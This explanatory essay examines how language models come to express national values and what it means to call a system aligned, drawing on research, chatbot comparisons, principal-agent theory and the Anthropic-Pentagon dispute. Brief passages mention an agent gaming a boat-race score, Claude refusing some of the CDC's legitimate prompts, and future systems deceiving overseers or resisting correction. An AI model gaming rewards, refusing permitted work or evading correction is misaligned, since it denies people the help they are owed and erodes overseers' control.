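# Whether AI systems trained with different national values can be aligned to one set of interests

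## How a language model comes to express values

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, including a chatbot's answers. Models from different countries answer some political questions differently. In *Chinese tech startup DeepSeek's chatbot sparks discussion about AI competition*, Leung (2025) reported the answers two chatbots gave when the Associated Press asked whether Taiwan is part of China. The chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, answered that Taiwan has been an integral part of China since ancient times, in words very similar to those of a 2022 Chinese government document. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, answered that it depends on one's perspective. It laid out the Chinese and Taiwanese positions and described the island as a "de facto independent country" with its own government, economy and military.

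Newer models still differ, but the pattern is less clear. The Taiwanese article *日智庫：中文問AI 三成答案偏中* (陳, 2026) describes how a Japanese institute asked nine models in August 2026 about human rights in Xinjiang, the region in western China where the government has held large numbers of Uyghurs in camps. Most of the models answered, in every language, that serious abuses exist. Kimi, from a Chinese company, usually denied the abuses in Chinese and declined to answer in Japanese or English.

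A developer's nationality does not determine how its model answers political questions. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) quotes a Chinese model, GLM-5.3 Flash, which was asked whether China violates human rights. Its reply begins with "Yes" and cites the United Nations. American chatbots also disagree with one another. When the conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026) asked several of them about Taiwan, Grok 4.2, from Elon Musk's company, dismissed the view that Taiwan is not a country as "a triumph of politics over reality." The group reported that the others would not give a direct answer.

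Many people influence what the user finally reads. Some did their work years before the user asked the question, and others set up software that runs seconds after the model answers.

### Pretraining

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the web. The developer's software compares the model's prediction of the next word in a passage with the actual word, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that word slightly more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody tells the model at this stage what is good or bad, but a model that can predict how an editorial or a sermon continues has learned much of what the writer thought, and judgments that are common in the collection become likely continuations. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and will extend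 a communist pamphlet about as readily as a libertarian one.

The developer decides what text goes into the collection, and Frazier (2026) points out in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution* that this choice may alter what the model produces. Much of the selection is automatic. Users of *Oasis* (2023), a software system for this task, assemble samples of good and bad web pages and train a small model, the filter, to tell them apart. The filter then sorts the web pages. Filters of this type are meant to keep text that resembles high-quality sources such as Wikipedia, so "quality" means similarity to examples that somebody picked. Other filters remove text that might do harm, and they depend on someone's list of what is harmful and to whom. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a benchmark of such filters that focuses on groups vulnerable to discrimination, warns that existing knowledge bases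 underrepresent post-colonial peoples.

A developer can only choose among texts that exist. According to TechNews' *日經亞洲：台灣發展本土生成式 AI，對抗中國內容影響* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, the Chinese-language text used to train ChatGPT and other leading models comes mainly from web content in simplified characters, which mainland China uses. Taiwan uses traditional characters and is building its own models partly for this reason. An American company that trains a model on Chinese text therefore takes in the effects of Chinese censors' decisions about what may appear online, whether or not it wants to. Governments also supply data directly. 三立新聞網's *紐時：中國輸出AI數據 北京論述影響全球知識體系*, citing The New York Times, describes a Chinese state effort to label and pool data at home and offer datasets to developing countries.

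### Post-training

A base model is a poor assistant, so in post-training developers turn it into a chat model, which answers questions but declines some of them. They have three main tools for this.

The simplest way to shape the values a language model expresses is to train it on example answers. People write questions together with replies they consider good, and the model learns to imitate the replies. Whoever writes the examples decides, for instance, whether the model takes a side on a question about Taiwan or describes the various positions.

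Human ratings are the next tool, and the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two answers to the same question and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, usually on the assumption that

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The developer then adjusts the chat model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. On disputed questions, this can nearly remove the preference of a large minority of raters from the output, even if no one at the company decided that it should. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer B. The formula then puts the two scores about 0.41 apart. If the starting model gave both answers equally often and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the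 best-scoring model under that penalty gives answer A about 98 percent of the time.

The company decides whom to hire as raters and what to tell them, but general instructions leave specific cases undecided. Axios' *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold* notes that a developer can train a chatbot to "respect human life" and must still decide how it handles a conversation about abortion.

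Written principles are the third tool. A developer can train the model on the principles themselves, or have people or another model grade its answers against them. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company may propose changes, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. The public can comment but does not vote. The document ranks instructions, with some rules that bind everybody and others that are defaults the user or a business building on the model can change. OpenAI says it writes all this down because models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree," and more intelligence would not settle which trade-offs a model should make.

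Anthropic, another American developer, has a longer document for its model Claude, called *Claude's Constitution*. Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of it, with comments from colleagues, outside academics, two Catholic clergymen and several Claude models, and they write that it plays a crucial role in training. Under its default of "professional reticence" on issues such as abortion, Claude may set out the arguments but should not volunteer an opinion. That default is also a value judgment, about how a machine that talks to millions of people should behave.

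It is hard for outsiders to tell how much such a document shapes the model. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany complains that Anthropic gives little context on how it uses the text in training. He also reads the document as generally putting the company's interests above those of users, but the text is more qualified. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be careful about legal and reputational harm to Anthropic, but not to favour the company's interests in other ways when helping people.

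A state can also write principles. In *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, Gardels quotes a 2023 statement by China's internet regulator that the output of generative AI "should embody core socialist values." A Chinese developer then has to turn that phrase into examples, ratings and filters.

### After training

The same finished model can give different answers under different instructions. Most chatbots receive a system prompt, which is text that the company running the product places before the conversation and that users normally do not see. It may set a tone, ban a topic or name the country where the product is in use. Ozerov found that some models answered more favourably to China when the system prompt placed them at a company in mainland China rather than one in the United States.

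The company that runs a product writes its system prompt, and that company need not be the model's developer. OpenAI promises never to use system prompts to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but the promise does not cover prompts written by other businesses that build on its models. It also does not rule out national versions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that the company would be open to adjusting answers for different users or countries. Developers have even less control over models that anyone can download for free. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* names Airbnb and Uber among the users of Qwen, the Chinese conglomerate Alibaba's model. A firm that runs its own copy can write the system prompt and train the model further, but it still starts from Alibaba's pretraining.

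Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, which gives website owners some influence over the answers. 陳 reports that eight Japanese government sites, including the foreign ministry's, block AI systems from fetching their pages, while the Chinese foreign ministry's site allows it.

The last step is filtering the model's output. Li (2025), in *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, asked DeepSeek's chatbot in English whether Taiwan is a sovereign state. The chatbot displayed a 662-word answer explaining that Taiwan governs itself in practice but lacks wide recognition. Seconds later, "Let's talk about something else" replaced it. Evidently the model wrote the answer and a separate program removed it. When Li asked in Chinese, the chatbot gave the official position at once. An outsider cannot tell whether that response came from the pretraining text, the post-training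 or a system prompt. The company that runs the service installs the filter, sometimes because a government requires it and sometimes by choice. OpenAI also counts monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers around its models.

### Preferences, interests and values

Alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what a specified person or group wants or needs, or what a specified standard requires. What people want can differ from what they need, so "aligned with human values" and "aligned with human interests" can mean different things, though developers use the two phrases interchangeably.

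A preference is what someone chooses or would choose. An interest is what is good for someone, whether or not they want it. A value is a standard by which someone judges what is good, right or important.

Suppose a retired bus driver has 200 dollars left at the end of the month. He would prefer to bet it on tonight's football match. But it is in his interest to spend it on a dentist, because he has been ignoring an infected tooth and treating it would do him more good than anything else the money could buy. One of his values is that a man with money to spare owes it to his family, and his nephew's school fees are due. An AI system with access to his account could place the bet, pay the dentist or pay the school, and its developer could describe any of the three as aligned with him.

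Human ratings record which answers people prefer. They reflect people's interests only to the extent that people prefer what is good for them. Askell and Carlsmith go further and ask Claude to attend to both a user's immediate desires and the user's "long-term flourishing." But someone has to judge what flourishing consists of, and that judgment will depend on some set of values. Some philosophers connect preferences more closely to interests by defining a person's interest as whatever he would want if he were fully informed and thinking clearly. The bus driver's bet presumably still fails that test, but it is hard to know what he would want if he were better informed.

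### Four things called national values

"National values" can refer to the opinions a population would give a pollster, or to its norms, the customary expectations people have of one another, such as who should look after an ageing parent. The term can also refer to a country's law or to its government's doctrine, meaning the state's official positions.

Official doctrine, law, public opinion and everyday behavior often conflict within one country. When Grok calls Taiwan a country, it departs from the doctrine of the American government, which has had no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan since 1979. On abortion, American opinion is divided and the law varies from state to state, so there is no single American position for a model to express. The Chinese rule about core socialist values is a legal requirement that expresses the ruling party's doctrine. It is weak evidence of what people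 in China think or how they behave, for example toward their parents.

Writers on the subject tend to conflate the values of companies, states and populations. Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, contrasts an individualist West with a China shaped by Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist ideas of interdependence, and concedes that this risks "reductive essentialism." His evidence is an early OpenAI mission statement and a Chinese regulator's rule, which express the views of a company and a state but don't establish what a population believes. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee similarly suggested to Gardels that every culture censors something, with China restricting criticism of the Party, the West certain speech about race and gender, and the Islamic world blasphemy. The comparison has some merit, since all three restrictions can shape a model. But the Chinese restriction is a government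 requirement, while the Western one Lee describes is mostly a social norm, which a company may defy without breaking the law.

A government's doctrine can differ from its population's values, which matters when governments claim to speak for a culture. According to the Lowy Institute's *United States, China or Russia*, authoritarian governments argue that their societies should not have to accept Western values embedded in AI systems. Their populations may or may not agree, and this is harder to find out where people cannot speak freely.

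### Two readings of the question

On one reading, the question is whether AI systems with different national values can all serve a given interest. Two doctors of different religions can treat the same infection, and a Chinese and an American model that disagree about Taiwan may give the same sound advice on purifying water. This is a question about how the systems behave. Values can get in the way even on health. Li saw DeepSeek's chatbot produce, and then delete, a passage saying that China's deaths from COVID-19 were probably much higher than the official count.

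On the other reading, the question is whether there is one set of human interests to serve. Gardels holds that no conception of the good life suits all peoples, and that the search for universal values must end in recognising that there are many. He may be right about values, but interests need not diverge in the same way, since people who disagree about God all need clean water. Agreement on values would not bring interests together either, since two governments that both value their territorial integrity can claim the same island.

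## What it means to be aligned to a principal

"Aligned" is an incomplete description, much as "north of" is. Nobody can check whether Lyon is "north of" until someone names another place, and nobody can check whether a chatbot is aligned until someone says with whom, with what of theirs, and in which matters. A complete claim has this form:

System S is aligned with target T of principal P in domain D, to some degree.

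The system is a model or the whole product that contains it. The principal is the person or body it acts for, such as a user, a company or a state. The target is what the system should fit, such as the principal's instructions or interests. The domain is a range of subjects or tasks. The claim includes a degree because no system fits its target perfectly.

Whether a system is aligned to a principal can depend on the domain, which people tend to leave out. Caution that suits the general public, for example, can get in the way of people who study dangerous diseases. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency to make the model usable for its mission, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern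 District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US government.

### Six possible targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things that a system might be aligned to: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Suppose the retired bus driver, who has 200 dollars left at the end of the month, types, "Put my spare money on tonight's match."

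Suppose a man tells an AI system to bet 200 dollars on a match but doesn't say which one. A system aligned with his instructions bets all of it, perhaps on a match he has never heard of. Gabriel gives a real example of such literalism, in which an artificial agent learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score. It went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

A system aligned with his intentions works out that he means his own team and his usual 20 dollars. Gabriel thought this might require a complete model of human language, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. Current chatbots can work out what people mean in most everyday requests. But a person can intend something foolish or cruel, and a system aligned with that intention will help with it.

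Revealed preferences are the ones a person shows by what he does. The driver has bet every month for years, so a system that follows his revealed preferences places the bet. But his behaviour doesn't show whether he loves football, hopes to get rich or has an addiction. Gabriel cites a mathematical form of this problem. When a system tries to infer a person's reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much he wants them, it finds many functions that make the observed behaviour the best possible. Even a function that scores every outcome at zero fits, because then no action is better than any other. Behaviour is also a poor guide to what people want in emergencies, which they rarely face, and to what they deserve, because people who have had little often learn to want less.

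Gabriel next considers what the driver would want if he were rational and informed. If he understood the odds and knew what an untreated tooth infection can do, he might well choose the dentist. But Gabriel, following David Hume, points out that a person who is fully informed and reasons well could still have any goal, including ruining himself or a neighbour. Some philosophers reply that a rational person would not choose a worthless goal, but they disagree about which goals are worthless.

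A system aligned with its principal's interests pays his dentist whether or not he would want it to. Gabriel finds this target attractive because people disagree less about well-being than about most moral questions. Most accounts of well-being include health, security, food, shelter, education and friendship. But he objects that something can be in a person's interest and still be wrong, as theft sometimes is. Interests also belong to particular people, so a system acting for a group needs a further rule for trading one member's interests against another's.

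A system aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society." By the driver's own standards, that means paying his nephew's school fees, but his society might judge otherwise, so choosing values as the target does not settle who the principal is. Gabriel still prefers this target because moral principles can combine the other targets. For example, a system can follow a person's directions unless they would harm someone else. OpenAI's Model Spec has roughly this structure, with fixed rules and adjustable defaults. Gabriel leaves open who has the right to choose the principles, which he considers one of the two main difficulties with the proposal.

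*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes existing alignment efforts as relying heavily on preferences inferred from users' choices or clicks, and reports an emerging consensus that this is insufficient.

### Principals and agents

Economists have a theory of what goes wrong when one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. For example, a homeowner who hires a roofer wants a roof that lasts, but the roofer also wants to get home early.

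*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies this theory to AI. It distinguishes three gaps in information. The homeowner can't see whether the roofer drives in every nail, which economists call moral hazard. Before she hired him, she couldn't tell whether he was any good, which they call adverse selection. And even if they both know the work is poor, she may not be able to prove it in court.

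In the economic theory, these gaps matter more than the conflict of wishes, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for trouble. If the homeowner could observe and prove everything, she could pay only for good work, and the roofer's wish to leave early would do her no harm. But even a roofer who wanted exactly what she wants could use nails that rust, because nobody told him about the salt air.

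LaCroix treats a human as the principal and an AI system as the agent. An alignment problem can arise whenever the system's objective differs from what the principal really wants, or whenever one side has information that the other lacks. In his view, an AI system, unlike the roofer, has no wishes of its own. It has only the objective that people programmed, and it goes wrong because nobody can specify an objective completely. "Programmed" is not quite accurate for language models, because developers train them on examples and ratings and cannot simply read off what they have learned. This makes the information problem worse than it is for the roofer's customer.

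LaCroix then describes three axes along which misalignment varies. The objectives axis is how well the system's formal objective captures the principal's goal. The information axis is how well people can observe and verify what the system does. The principals axis covers how many people have a stake in the system and how far they differ. Progress on one axis does not guarantee progress on another. For example, a company could give a model an objective that exactly captures the company's goal and open every part of the model to inspection, but the model could still serve the company at its customers' expense.

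The axes also interact. When police use a model to predict crime, the developer may train it on old arrest records, which are a poor measure of crime and don't show how they were produced. The residents of heavily policed streets are most affected and have the least access to anyone who could correct the model.

LaCroix counts these residents among the principals, but this uses the word loosely, since they delegated nothing. A pedestrian hit by a taxi has been wronged, but he was not its customer. It is clearer to say that the system may be aligned with the police department and harmful to the residents, and then to ask whether it should have a different principal or stricter limits. LaCroix's practical conclusion does not depend on calling the residents principals. He thinks people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what sacrifices, and he regards that as a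 problem for institutions as well as engineers.

### Narrower and wider uses of the word

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano deliberately used a narrow definition, in which an AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. This is usually called intent alignment. By this definition, an assistant who books the wrong flight because she misheard the date is still aligned with her employer, but one who books it to collect a commission is not. Christiano separated bad motives from mistakes because he thought the two failures need different research. His definition doesn't specify who the operator is.

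Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit distinguish two kinds of alignment in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022). A system is directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also takes account of everyone else it affects. The distinction comes from the economics of externalities, the costs that a transaction imposes on outsiders. For example, a factory's control system may do everything the owner wants and still poison the river. Better direct alignment would not help the people downstream, who need either legal protection or a socially aligned system.

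*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that research has tended to focus on the instructions, intentions or preferences of a single human operator. It argues that aligning AI with a society requires principles that people choose together, because otherwise some would impose their views on others. But "society" could mean a town, a country or all of humanity, and some people deny that humanity can be a principal at all.

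Researchers disagree about what has to be aligned, as well as what it should be aligned to. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals that are all called AI alignment. The first is task reliability, which means that the model does what people ask of it. Researchers study this through behaviour they can measure, such as whether the model follows an instruction or invents a fact. For the second, social judiciousness, they study the system in use, among the people and institutions around it, and ask whether it worsens an undesirable trend such as inequality or misinformation. For the third, takeover avoidance, they worry about the goals of future systems much more capable than people, and want to be sure that those systems will not pursue something harmful and resist correction.

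These ideals can conflict in practice, even between researchers who would both say they work on alignment. A researcher who cares about misinformation will want models to invent fewer facts. One who fears an AI takeover may object unless the change comes with other safeguards, because a model that knows the facts better is also more capable of deceiving its overseers.

Even Jha and colleagues are inconsistent about who the principal is. They introduce task reliability as carrying out the tasks users set, define it as doing "that which we want it to do," and later judge it by the developer's intentions. Users and developers often want the same thing from a chatbot, which is probably why this slip is so common, but sometimes they want different things.

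### A refusal that a regulator requires

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a massacre, and the chatbot changes the subject because a regulator forbids discussing it, as can happen under Chinese content rules. The chatbot is closely aligned with the regulator's instructions in this domain.

Whether the refusal is aligned with the developer depends on whether alignment means serving the developer's interests or its preferences. Obeying the rule keeps the company in business, so the refusal is in its interest, at least while the rule lasts, but its engineers might still prefer to let the model answer. The refusal doesn't follow the user's instructions, and if he is a student who needs to know what happened, it also fails his interests.

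Some refusals required by law still serve the user. For example, a law might forbid chatbots to tell a 14-year-old how to live on 500 calories a day. Refusing would go against her instructions but serve her interests. A censor can similarly argue that discussing a forbidden subject would upset public order and that silence protects everyone. That claim about the population's interests needs its own evidence, because the system's obedience to the regulator doesn't support it.

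Whether a system is aligned to a principal can also depend on whether one means the model or the whole product. DeepSeek's chatbot displayed a long answer about Taiwan and then erased it. The model had done what the user asked, so a researcher who tested only the model would have called it helpful and missed the erasure.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In a 2026 dispute, a developer and a state, Anthropic and the US government, wanted different things from the same model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed many uses that Anthropic forbids to ordinary customers, including some offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

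In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on the use of Claude and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence contracts, or perhaps invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

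Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on February 26 that the company could not "in good conscience" accept. He acknowledged that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he wrote that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values," and that some uses are "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do."

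Those objections belong in different places in the schema. The reliability objection concerns the degree of alignment, because Claude might pick the wrong target, or collect more information about Americans than the officer using it intended, and so fail by the Department's own standards. Better models could remove that objection. The objection about democratic values concerns the target of alignment, and it would apply even to a model that never made a mistake.

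On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth wrote that the Department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose," and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote more soberly that operational control belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

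The government has a stronger case than some of its language suggests. Voters choose the president and Congress writes the law, but nobody elected Anthropic. A commander who depends on a model also needs to know that it will work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, Thayer (2026) stresses that a vendor creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, declared that Anthropic's leaders had once said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits.

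On surveillance, Anthropic replied that lawmakers wrote the existing law before AI made such surveillance practical, so "lawful" permits things that nobody debated. It also offered to help the Department move to another supplier. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's announcement. The main disagreement is over who should set the limits when the law is silent or out of date, and neither side's position on that follows from a fact about Claude.

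The two sides also disagreed about how much power Anthropic had over the model. Michael warned in a memorandum that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it runs on the Department's systems. Anthropic's two prohibitions existed only in the contract, so the company could not enforce them by technical means. An officer could break those terms with a model that did exactly what he told it to. The government's lawyers resorted to arguing that AI models are too large and opaque for the Department to evaluate like ordinary hardware. That complaint falls on LaCroix's information axis.

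Courts have ruled both ways, under different laws. On August 27 Lin set aside a designation under a statute about adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, but noted that the Department may choose its suppliers. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate exclusion 2–1 under a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that the Department will need newer models because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." Anthropic trains all of those models, so it keeps some influence over them even without a remote switch. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why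 Anthropic does it." Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception and did not cover "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The exclusion remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear it.

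Both sides claimed to speak for the country. Hegseth called Anthropic's stance "fundamentally incompatible with American principles," and Amodei appealed to democratic values and Americans' privacy. So calling Claude an American model doesn't settle who its principal is. The Department, the company and the people the Department might watch are all American, and they may want incompatible things here.

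### Aligned systems that work against each other

Two AI systems can each be aligned to their own principal and still be opponents. Suppose two people negotiate the price of a used van through AI agents. The seller would accept as little as 8,000 dollars, and the buyer would pay up to 10,000. Any price in that range splits a total gain of 2,000 dollars between them, so every extra dollar one agent wins comes from the other agent's principal. The agents compete because each serves its own principal well, not because either is defective, and improving either one would make the bargaining harder. They still share an interest in reaching a deal, since neither principal gains anything without one.

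Two agents can each serve their own principal faithfully and still leave both principals worse off. Suppose two companies fish the same waters, and each has an AI system that sets its catch. If both hold back, each earns 10 million dollars a year. If both overfish, each earns 6 million. If only one overfishes, it earns 12 million and the other earns 4 million. A system that decides for one company alone will choose to overfish, because its company then earns 12 million instead of 10 if the other holds back, and 6 million instead of 4 if the other overfishes. Both systems reason correctly, but each company earns 4 million less than if both had held back.

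In Korinek and Balwit's terms, these systems are directly aligned but socially misaligned. The companies could sign an enforceable agreement, a government could set quotas, or the owners could tell both systems to maximise joint profits. Any of these would solve the problem without requiring either system to follow its principal more closely.

If two AI systems are each aligned with their own principal, we cannot infer whether either system is good for the other's principal. We could infer that it is if the two principals' targets coincided in the relevant domain, as they sometimes do. Two rival states may each have a system that forecasts earthquakes, and neither loses when the other's improves. But if one state's system searches for weaknesses in the other's military networks, and the other state's system defends them, each can fully obey its own state while frustrating the other. Two governments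 could therefore truthfully describe their systems as aligned without their citizens knowing whether the systems serve any common interest.

### Alignment as a technical ability

Many engineers would reply that this issue is entirely political, and that alignment is the ability to make a system hit whatever target someone chooses. On this view, disputes about which target to choose don't affect alignment. Gabriel uses the term "simple thesis" for a version of this view, which holds that researchers can solve the technical problem now and people can load in whatever values they like later.

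The formula that turns raters' choices into scores works the same way whether the raters live in Ohio or Sichuan, and Christiano's question of how to build a machine that tries to do what its operator wants is hard whoever the operator is. A method that lets developers steer a system reliably would be a real achievement and deserves a name. But the ability to steer a system is a property of the method, or of the people who control the training. Even if a developer could align a system with any of many targets, we still wouldn't know which one it fits now. A company that calls its model "aligned" and means only that it can steer the model has therefore told its users very little.

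Gabriel also doubts that training methods are neutral between the targets a system might be aligned to. He had in mind reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward. That suits utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise happiness, better than a theory of rights, which forbids certain acts however much good they would do. This worry has lost some of its force since 2020, because developers now also train models on principles written in ordinary language, which can include flat prohibitions. It still applies, though, because developers still adjust models towards higher scores. Training on a single score can also leave a minority of raters with almost no influence, so it fails if the target is to serve each rater according to his own preference, however well engineers apply it.

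Engineers must choose a target before they finish, because they need one to test their work against. Some researchers hope to avoid the choice by having systems learn values from human behaviour. Gabriel argues that someone must still decide whose behaviour to use, and whether to leave out people who are plainly cruel.

The ability to align a model to any chosen goal mainly reassures whoever chooses the goal. The appeals court's majority accepted that Anthropic can shape each new version of Claude, and treated that ability as a risk to the Department. Users of a censored chatbot have a similar reason to worry, because if its developer gets better at steering the model, the regulator will get more thorough refusals.

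## What it means to be aligned to a nation or a culture

People call models "aligned with China" or "aligned with American values," which makes a whole nation the principal, but they rarely specify what the model should match or follow. Each of the four senses of "national values" gives a different target. The model might match the distribution of opinions in the population, follow the nation's norms, obey its laws, or repeat its government's doctrine.

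Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she may take a job abroad and leave her 78-year-old father alone in their village. In her country, 55 percent of people tell pollsters that grown children are free to move away. Her relatives and neighbours still expect a daughter to stay, including some who told pollsters the opposite. The law requires her to contribute to her father's upkeep but lets her live where she likes. The government, worried about emigration, teaches that young people who leave are letting the nation down.

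If the chatbot tells her to go and send money home, it agrees with most people and keeps within the law, but it goes against the norm and the doctrine. If it tells her to stay, it pleases the neighbours and the government but contradicts the majority. Neither answer matches the spread of opinion. To match it, the chatbot would have to give opposite advice to women in the same position, telling 55 of every 100 that they may go and the other 45 that they may not.

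Real models also meet one of these standards and fail another. DeepSeek's chatbot repeated Chinese doctrine on Taiwan almost word for word. But when Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave twenty models the same surveys for *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, DeepSeek's models answered moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people.

Researchers use "cultural alignment" to mean different things. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour reflects a culture's norms, meaning common beliefs about what is "desirable and proper." *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the distribution of judgments that members of a community make in particular situations. *C-VARC* (2025), a collection of 257,609 short moral rules for testing and training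 models, bases its framework on a doctrine, China's core socialist values.

### Measuring a match with public opinion

Most of the experiments compare models with public opinion, probably because pollsters have already collected the data. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) introduced a common method in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They compiled 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey into a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. One question is whether men make better business executives than women. For each question, they recorded the probability a model assigned to each answer and the share of people in each country who chose it.

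They then scored how similar the two sets of percentages were. If P is the model's distribution over the answers, Q is the nation's, and M is the average of the two, the score for one question is

similarity = 1 − √( ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M) ),

where D(P‖M) is the sum, over all the answers, of P × log₂(P/M). D measures how far a distribution departs from the average. The square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The model's score for a country is its average over all the questions.

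Suppose a model answers yes to a question with 90 percent probability and no with 10 percent. In nation A, 70 percent of people say yes and 30 percent no. The average of the two distributions is 80 percent yes and 20 percent no. The two D terms are about 0.053 and 0.041, half their sum is 0.047, and the square root of that is about 0.22. Subtracting this from 1 gives the model a score of about 0.78 with nation A. In nation B, 40 percent say yes and 60 percent no, and the same calculation gives about 0.54.

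The model matches neither nation, although it is closer to A and a headline might call it aligned with A. Three in ten people in A say no, while the model almost never does. The two nations score 0.74 with each other, so the model is only slightly closer to A than B is.

Durmus and colleagues tested an early Anthropic model, whose answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America. Its answers were still a poor match for Americans' answers. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent. In the surveys, 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose the economy.

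Telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country moved its answers closer to those of people there, but partly because it relied on stereotypes. About 31 percent of Americans and 31 percent of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. When asked how a Russian would answer, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 74 percent, and its explanation was that Russians hold to traditional family values and Orthodox morality. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak that language.

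### Chinese and American models on the same surveys

That model's closeness to Americans is not very surprising, because an American company trained it mostly on English text and on ratings from North Americans. To find out whether Chinese models are closer to Chinese people, Haslett and colleagues tested ten models from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, and ten from American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

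The researchers used two surveys. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and people rate how well each one describes them from 1 to 5. From the World Values Survey, the researchers took 19 actions, such as divorce and euthanasia, which people rate from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). For comparison, they had answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants, and to the World Values Survey from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 Americans. They gave each model each survey 20 times in each condition and averaged its answers.

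Some people give high ratings to everything, so the researchers normalised the ratings by subtracting each respondent's average and dividing by the spread of their ratings. Then they computed the cosine similarity between each model and each person, which is 1 if the two have the same pattern of priorities, around 0 if their patterns are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. For example, someone who rates three actions 9, 6 and 3 has a similarity of 1 with someone who rates them 6, 5 and 4. The method captures what people care about most relative to other things, but not how strict they are overall.

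All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese participants. On the World Values Survey, a model's similarity to a Chinese participant was on average 0.30 lower than its similarity to an American one. This gap was roughly 0.285 for the Chinese models and 0.315 for the American ones, a difference of only 0.03. On the moral questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18, with no detectable difference between Chinese and American models.

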